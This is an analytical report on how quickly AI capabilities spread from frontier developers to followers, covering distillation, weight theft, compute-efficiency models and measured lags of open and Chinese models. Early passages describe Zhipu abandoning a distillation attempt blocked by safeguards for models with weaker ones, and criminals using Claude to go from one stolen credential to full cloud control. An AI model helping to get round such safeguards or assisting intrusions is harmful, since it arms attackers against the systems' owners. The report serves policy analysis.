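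A leading developer can also refuse to sell its best model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. It also says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. Strict controls at one company may therefore achieve little if a competitor sells similar capabilities with looser controls.

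### Staff, publications and stolen weights

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and they also talk to one another. Lambert says people in Silicon Valley commonly go home and discuss their companies' technical secrets with friends, while Chinese laboratories build openly on one another's methods. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

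The leaders also learn from other developers by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. A follower that learns a new method still has to work out which details matter and run the training, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently have to do most of the research themselves despite what they learn from others.

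Stealing the weights would save much more. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters fits in 200 gigabytes, less than many portable drives hold. The thief would need the same hardware as someone who downloads an open model, but could obtain a frontier system that its owner never meant to release, which would eliminate the lag on the day of the theft.

The seven companies are accused only of obtaining answers through accounts and resellers. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says that the White House accused foreign entities in a memo of breaking into American networks to extract frontier models. But the campaigns the memo describes are distillation, and the resulting copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

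Outsiders can't easily check how well AI companies protect their weights, and corporate security in general gives little reason for confidence. Anthropic's September report describes attacks in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, used Claude. In one case they went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AI companies presumably guard their weights more carefully than that victim guarded its systems, but they also have to expect attacks from governments.

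### Builders and users

Two kinds of actor use these routes. A *builder* can train new systems. Moonshot is a builder even if everything Anthropic alleges is true, because it also trains large models of its own. A *user* can run and alter an existing system but can't produce a more capable general one.

The five-premise argument starts from the falling cost of creating a capability, so it is about developers who build their own models. Such a developer could eventually overtake the leaders if the leaders slowed down. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets roughly the abilities its developer gave it. Premise 3 therefore holds for these users as long as open models remain well behind the frontier, but it fails immediately for anyone who has stolen the leader's newest model.

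Potential users far outnumber builders, so some will almost certainly take risks. For users of older systems, the reassuring conclusion depends mainly on premise 5, and it is harder to defend because many people may run the same system at once without its safeguards. The boundary between users and builders can also shift. Lambert expects people to adapt Kimi K3 until it matches the best closed models in some specialised fields, and a copied system that was good enough at AI research could help a user become a builder. Epoch AI expects such research help to favour the companies with the most compute, because they can run more copies of the best models.

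## Whether the biggest spenders stay ahead

Falling training costs help the leaders as well as their followers. A method that lets a small company train last year's best model for a tenth of the price also lets a large company train a better model at the old price. Premise 3, that the frontier is well ahead by the time others reach a given capability, depends on whether the large company's gains keep up with the small company's.

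### One curve, two effects

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give a simple model of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests i dollars in training compute. The price and speed of hardware determine how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance those operations produce, p = f_a(b). Together,

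p = f_a(f_h(i)).

A graph of AI performance against investment is a rising curve. Better chips and algorithms shift the curve up and to the left, so a given level of performance takes less money (the *access effect*) and a given budget buys more performance (the *performance effect*).

Their example has three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget that isn't trying to lead, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At first nobody can reach it. One round of improvements brings it within the large investor's budget, a second within the company's and a third within the individual's. By then the other two are far beyond the threshold. If the budgets were $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, and the cost of X fell 4.2-fold a year, each actor would reach X 3.2 years after the one before.

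At any given date, performance rises with spending along the same curve for every developer, so whoever spends most has the best model. That model crosses each capability threshold before the others do, whether the capability is useful or harmful. The leaders therefore discover dangerous capabilities first.

Pilz and colleagues point out that the first developer to train a model with a dangerous ability may not be the first to notice that ability. A developer that doesn't test thoroughly may find out only after release, when people are already misusing the model. Some dangerous abilities may also need little compute. The first AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a small laboratory could conceivably be the first to build a specialised biological model that helps people make weapons.

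### What keeps a leader in front

The leaders' advantage lasts only while extra performance is valuable. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a richer developer can't do noticeably better. Such a ceiling can be technical, because no more can be learned from the data, or practical, as when a voice control that recognises twenty commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers catch up. Steeply diminishing returns have much the same effect. The leader may still dominate its market through existing products and economies of scale, but that won't give it a stronger AI system.

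In its simplest form, the model also assumes that everyone shares the gains in efficiency, but in practice the leaders keep some to themselves. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon have their own chips. Proprietary advances like these lengthen the lead, while open weights and theft shorten it. Pilz and colleagues add that the gap could narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of capability. The caution that makes a leader trustworthy may therefore reduce the lead that premise 3 requires.

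The leaders also have to keep outspending everyone else. So far they have done so by a growing margin. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. After DeepSeek's cheap models alarmed investors in early 2025, Epoch AI argued that efficiency would raise spending on compute, as it had already done while investment grew more than a thousandfold. DeepSeek's main innovations also work at the largest scale, so they give rich developers a reason to spend even more on training, while distillation mostly just widens access.

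Spending on computers eventually levelled off, however. It rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI thinks spending on AI could follow the same path if AI stops becoming more useful, but doesn't expect this, because AI may be able to replace human labour on a large scale.

### A gap that peaks and closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, let the leader's spending grow exponentially for as long as it likes and still conclude that its advantage disappears. They begin with the relation between compute and loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

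L = A · C^(−α) + L₀.

Here C is effective compute, the raw number of operations multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α is 0.155, so doubling C removes only about a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss.

Two developers start with $1,000 each. One always spends $1,000 on a training run, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which adds a factor of 1.4 a year, and better algorithms, which add 2.8. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 14-fold for the big spender. After t years the gap between their losses is

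ΔL = A · C₀^(−α) · [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)],

where C₀ is the compute they both started with. Each term in the brackets shrinks towards zero. The big spender's term shrinks faster, so the gap opens at first. Later the big spender has almost no avoidable loss left to remove, and the other developer closes in.

The gap is largest when its rate of change is zero, which gives

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years.

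C₀ cancels out, so the date of the peak doesn't depend on the starting budget. The table uses their values of A = 1070 and 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

| Years | Big spender's budget | Gap in loss | Tokens needed to tell the models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 14 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 79 |

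After ten years, the big spender pays 336,000 times as much as its rival but has less than half the advantage it had when it paid 70 times as much.

The last column, from another of their calculations, shows the average number of tokens of ordinary text that an ideal judge would need to decide which model predicts better, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The number rises as the models converge, but after fifteen years it is still only about 80 tokens, a short paragraph. Human readers would need far more, but the models converge slowly and remain different for a long time.

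The *lag* keeps growing, unlike the gap in loss. When that gap peaks, the developer with the fixed budget has reached the level that the big spender passed 1.6 years earlier. After ten years it is 4.8 years behind. The gap in loss still shrinks because the big spender's later years brought such small improvements. A government that wants time to prepare for a new capability would care about the lag, and by that measure the leaders in this model pull further ahead.

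How soon the gap peaks and how large it gets depend on the assumptions. With an exponent of 0.057, from earlier research on scaling, the peak comes after nine or ten years. If the leader kept every algorithmic improvement secret and the other developer gained only from cheaper hardware, then by the same method the gap would peak after 5.8 years at about 0.55, nearly three times as high, and would have shrunk by only about a tenth by year ten.

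People who run models without training them should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. When that cost falls tenfold, a user can run a model ten times larger for the same money, and such a model takes about a hundred times as much compute to train if its training data grows in proportion. Eventually the user can afford to run the best model in existence, though that helps only if its owner makes it available.

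One of the three, Jayson Lynch, told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." His claim goes further than the paper's mathematics, which is about predicting text. Gundlach and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they note that the few tokens in a text that involve arithmetic hardly affect the average loss, although a model must learn arithmetic to predict them. Their analysis also treats human text as a fixed body that models gradually exhaust. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that no human text contains, and they are unsure whether their result would still hold with those methods. Their data on trained models were also inconclusive.

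### Bounded and unbounded measures

A group that includes all three of them returned to the problem a year later. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether the gap closes depends on how performance is measured. They consider any measure P that rises smoothly with training compute, or at least never falls, and ask how the gap in P changes between two developers whose effective compute grows at different exponential rates.

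If P has an upper limit, the gap always goes to zero, because both developers approach the same limit, one sooner than the other. Loss behaves this way, and so does every test with a maximum score of 100 per cent.

If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also requires P to be reasonably well behaved at very high levels of compute.) If two developers' compute grows by factors of a and b a year, the logarithm of each developer's compute grows linearly, and the ratio between the two logarithms approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grows exactly like log log C leaves a permanent gap. At the rates of 14 and 3.92, that gap is about 0.66.

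Very few measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute increases a million-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations. In practice, the big spender keeps its advantage permanently on nearly any measure without a ceiling. The gap widens by the same amount every year if P grows like log C, and exponentially if P grows like a power of C.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. The other wants to hand over the longest job that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure, and the length of that job has no upper limit.

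Suppose a cheap agent gets each step of a job wrong 1 per cent of the time, and an expensive agent 0.1 per cent. On a ten-step job, they succeed about 90 and 99 per cent of the time. The cheap agent can complete jobs of up to about 69 steps at least half the time, and the expensive one jobs of up to about 693. A few years later, the cheap agent's error rate has fallen to 0.1 per cent and the expensive agent's to 0.001 per cent. For an engineer who checks the work every ten steps, the difference in success rates has shrunk from nine percentage points to one, but an engineer who delegates long jobs and accepts the same even odds of success can now give the cheap agent about 693 steps and the expensive one about 69,000.

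Even where the gap is certain to close in theory, it may widen for years first. Fogelson and colleagues drew rough curves from tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. They assumed that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at about 55 per cent of the speed. By their formulas, the leader's success rate on four-hour tasks is some 32 percentage points higher than the other developer's at the start of 2030, and only 0.2 points higher by 2040. They stress that the curves are stylised, not forecasts.

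### Thresholds and opponents

Chess shows how the danger of a lagging system can depend on whether it is measured against people or against the best system. In a common model of playing strength, a random draw decides each game, and stronger players hold more tickets. Suppose a world champion has one ticket, a chess program on a cheap phone has a thousand, and the best program has a million. The phone program would beat the champion in 99.9 per cent of games, and the best program could hardly improve on that. The phone program's lag therefore makes almost no difference to someone who only wants to beat people. Against the best program, however, it would lose 99.9 per cent of its games, as the champion would against the phone program.

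Some harmful acts require a fixed level of skill, and further skill adds little. Fogelson and colleagues mention reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through key steps in making a chemical or biological weapon. Everyone whose effective compute keeps growing eventually gains these capabilities, even if frontier developers stay ahead on other tasks.

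Other harmful acts depend on how much an attacker can do, or on who is resisting. There is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast it can act or how well it can adapt to an active defender. An AI system that has to get past a stronger one to do damage may never catch up. But the stronger system may still fail to stop the attack, because finding a flaw and repairing it are different skills and may not improve together.

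Premise 3 can therefore be true of two systems for one kind of harm and false for another. A lagging system may be far behind the frontier in any direct contest and still be skilled enough to help someone culture a pathogen. Seizing permanent control of the world looks more like a contest, because others would try to prevent it. This somewhat supports the view that late developers are more likely to cause a recoverable catastrophe than an existential one, but only if someone with a stronger system resists.

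Safety scores need to be read with the same care. If a test shows that models misbehave half as often each year, but their growing power triples the damage each failure does, the expected harm grows by 50 per cent a year even though the score improves.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The convergence models assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate. But if AI systems do the research, a developer's rate of progress depends on how good its systems are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a strong version of this idea, common among people who expect one country or company to dominate, in which any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, and at an accelerating pace, once AI does the research.

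Suppose, for example, that the leader is six months ahead when its AI systems begin to make its research go ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. Even if the follower then speeds up just as much, it remains six months behind, and that gap now represents five years of progress at the old pace. Copying also becomes less useful, because a follower that needs three months to train its version of a new model ends up with one that is two and a half years out of date by the old standard.

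It is uncertain whether research can speed up that much. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds research labour, but the easy discoveries run out, so each further advance takes more labour than the last. If r is below 1 after full automation, the second effect is stronger and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those estimates held and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

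Several obstacles could hinder an intelligence explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some fields depend on data that is slow to collect from the physical world. Compute may be the most important obstacle. The limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. If so, the companies with the most compute would still do the most research, but their lead would not reinforce itself in the same way.

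Followers would also have automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs. A rival with a tenth of the compute and an equally good system could run hundreds of thousands. How far the rival fell behind would depend on how much the leader's extra researchers added, and many of them might duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment to finish.

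Distillation and departing staff could also carry the gains to followers and shorten the lead. Leaks are less likely if the leader uses its best system only for its own research, which Chan and colleagues say could happen largely out of outsiders' sight. Automation would also leave fewer people who could take the methods elsewhere. Theft would become more serious, because stolen weights would include the automated researcher. But Chan and colleagues list the spread of capabilities among the things that could stop one actor from gaining unchecked power. People who argue against lagging developers tend to overlook this benefit of leaks.

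Evidence from 2026 shows rapid automation, but not yet a runaway lead. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May, up from low single digits in January 2025. By its own measurements, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Neither figure measures how much faster the company's models improved as a result. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

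In April, Epoch AI described the gains from AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. There is less evidence about leaks, since the distillation campaigns reveal little about research that a company keeps secret.

The most direct estimate comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how better AI helps produce still better AI. Its rough calculation suggests that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains have not reached that threshold but are probably approaching it. However, they rely on an earlier version of the same work, so the two papers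 count as one piece of evidence.

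## How far behind later developers are

Premise 3 requires the frontier to stay well ahead. Researchers usually test this by comparing open-weight models with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, because outsiders can run the same tests on both. Epoch AI points out that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. Studies of "open" models and studies of "Chinese" models therefore mostly cover the same lagging models.

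### Two ways to count a lag

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and it reached several test scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. This pair of models gives a lag of 4.3 months. A study repeats the comparison for many scores or dates and averages the lags.

The 4.3-month figure is a *backward-looking lag*, the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. The *forward-looking lag* is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. It has to be forecast because it can't be observed yet. Some studies also give a gap in points, the difference between the frontier's and the follower's scores on the same day.

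The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if the follower will improve as fast as the frontier recently did. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind, and the frontier gained those 8 points in the last four months. The backward-looking lag is four months. But if the follower gains 12 points a year, it will need eight months to reach the frontier's current level, so the forward-looking lag is eight months. A government that wants to know when a newly discovered capability will spread needs the forward-looking lag, but nearly all published figures are backward-looking. Those figures are too short for that purpose whenever the frontier has just sped up.

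### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured how much later open models reached the same scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a given date, open models were an average of 7 points behind, with an interval of 0 to 14.

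The lag varied a lot over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different procedure. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test scores. The average lag was four months under this criterion, and six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

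For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so under the strict rule Kimi was at least five months behind at release. But both scores have error margins several points wide, so under the lenient rule the two models probably count as equal. The strict rule seems closer to the truth on average. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points is about seven months.

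Using the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. This is twice the figure for open models over nearly the same period. One reason is that Meta's Llama models, which were sometimes close to the frontier, are open but not Chinese. Another is that this study counted two models as tied only if their scores were within one point of each other. When the study ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, released nine months after o3 in January 2026, scores about one point above it in Epoch AI's later table.

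### The government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, with capabilities similar to GPT-5's. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

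CAISI gave the models nine tests in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, and put the abilities on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by about 14, so it should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

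Most of this difference comes from three of the tests. V4 scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language, 46 to 79 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 32 to 71 on a set of hacking challenges. The questions in PortBench and in the part of ARC-AGI-2 used are not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. On the other six tests, V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5.

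The evaluation is open to several criticisms. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the challenges. It also gave the five fields equal weight, so a single puzzle test counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. And it limited how many tokens a model could use per task, which hurts models that reason at greater length. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one of the coding tests are lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of its token limits. But CAISI committed to the list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones V4 did badly on. The Department of Commerce has a stake in an American lead, but DeepSeek has at least as strong a stake in its own results.

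CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed at the level of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. However, the reported results don't include a test of abstract reasoning, which had been one of V4's weak points. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4, scoring 42 per cent to V4's 44. Part of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from the change in tests.

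In a broader comparison across 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, the best open models in 2026 were also further behind on tests with private questions (8 to 10 months) than on tests with public ones (4 to 6 months). On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 made many people doubt that the United States still had a lead. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fable 5 was about five weeks old at the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one week old. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China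 wages open-weight insurgency*.

Of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none covered cyber security, biology or chemistry.

The same analyst estimated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, both of which are broad indexes. The Epoch result is a better guide to general ability. The Artificial Analysis index caps scores at 100 and gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, on which developers can readily train a model to do well. The Epoch index has no ceiling and takes account of how hard each test is. The Epoch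 estimate is based on a score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from early results, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's first tests on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

scaling01 also made one of the few forecasts of a forward-looking lag. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the analyst estimated its score at 161. If past trends continue, the best Chinese model will reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot's own trend is steeper relative to its latest model and gives December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. Both forecasts are uncertain, especially since Mythos Preview's score is a conversion from a different index that Anthropic runs. Even so, they suggest that followers will take about twice as long to reach the April frontier as K3's backward-looking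 lag would suggest.

### Cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it reported that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

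AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model when it was released.

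AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Still, they are consistent with an earlier finding by CAISI, from November 2025, that Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test but lower than the older Opus 4 on cyber security and software engineering tasks that require a model to act on its own. Later developers seem to catch up with the frontier at answering questions sooner than at carrying out long pieces of work.

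The shorter lag in AISI's July figures may not last. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index. That estimate comes from different tests, so it doesn't prove that the lag has grown again, but it doesn't support the idea that the lag is steadily shrinking.

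Kimi K3 did not match those jumps either. In their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes found it significantly below the newest frontier models. One part of the test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this is consistent with a lag of four to seven months.

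Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes K3 as a clear improvement over GLM-5.2. K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much more reliably, but had no verified solution in the hardest set of challenges.

### Why the figures differ

The choice of test can change a model's measured lag by a factor of three or more.

| Follower | Tests | Roughly level with | Lag in months |
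|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's own coding tests | between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
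| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | latest American models | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch index, preliminary (scaling01) | between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The developers' own tests give the shortest lags. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train on similar tasks. Epoch AI thinks makers of open models may do more of this than the leading closed companies, and warns that its figure of four months may be too low as a result. Its furniture test, in which models answer questions about assembly using photographs of three partly built pieces of IKEA furniture, is harder to prepare for. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on it.

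The lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests may be somewhat too high, for two reasons. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's service, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which could make the closed frontier look better than it is.

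The amount of computing a model does while it works also affects the result. AISI allowed every model up to 100 million tokens in the simulated network. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4 runs. If repeated attempts help, the lag is shorter when attackers have equal budgets than when they have equal numbers of tokens. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models, which a small adjustment can sometimes improve. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores rose by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

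Unreleased models make the lag longer than the studies measure, because every study dates the frontier by what companies have announced or released, and the companies use their models earlier than that. Anthropic's employees had some version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Adding six weeks to a lag of six months makes it seven and a half months. The longer lag is the relevant one if developers use their own newest systems for defence, but the lag should be measured from release if hospitals and power companies have to defend themselves with models they can buy.

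Together, the results suggest a backward-looking lag of about six months for the best open models in 2026, and perhaps eight months on unfamiliar or long tasks. The estimates under three months come from tests that developers chose themselves or can easily train for.

### What a few months mean in capability

How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast the frontier moves. One measure of the frontier is the length of software task that the best models can complete half the time, counted in the time the task takes a person. scaling01 puts the doubling time of this length at about four months. At that rate, a follower L months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4), which is 2 for a lag of four months, about 2.8 for six months and 4 for eight months. If the best models can do a job that takes a person sixteen hours, a follower eight months behind can do one that takes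 four. At the seven-month doubling time that Fogelson and colleagues assumed, the factor for eight months would be only 2.2.

The data so far support premise 3 in that the frontier has stayed ahead. Every model at the top of the Epoch index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Kimi K3 did not change that in July 2026. But the lead is modest, a factor of three or four in task length. A follower can partly make up for it by dividing a long job into shorter ones, at least when a person or another program can combine the results.

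### From the data centre to a gaming computer

The best open models need expensive servers, so their release dates don't show when an ordinary person can run something similar at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. These models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to the copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

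Epoch AI's list of its work on open models includes no newer estimate, but its May 2026 scores allow a rough check. A hosted Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for such a card, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score ten months earlier. If a copy on a home computer performs as well as the hosted version, the delay is still a little under a year.

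Models that run on phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a free model that runs entirely on a phone, matches GPT-4o, which was released 23 months earlier. He bases this on HumanEval, an old test of short programming exercises, so the delay in matching all of GPT-4o's abilities is probably longer.

### Small groups and individuals

These lags are for well-funded companies. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the price per operation of DeepSeek-V3's final run, that training would cost about $16 million, excluding experiments and salaries.

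There is much less evidence on small groups that train their own models. One example in Epoch AI's data is OLMo 2 13B, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released in December 2024 with two universities. Training it took 4.6 × 10²³ operations, about 1.5 times as many as GPT-3 in 2020. DeepSeek-V3, released the same month, took about seven times as many as OLMo 2 13B, and xAI's Grok 3, released two months later, took about 760 times as many.

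Epoch AI gives no index score for OLMo 2 13B, but one can be estimated from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was trained with almost the same amount of compute. Gemma 2 9B scored 119.5 in June 2024, while GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. If the Allen Institute used its compute as well as Google did, OLMo 2 13B was still below GPT-4's level 21 months after GPT-4's release. This is only one comparison, and the Allen Institute had far more money than most groups. The result is consistent with the wait of one to three years that falling training costs imply for a developer with $5 million.

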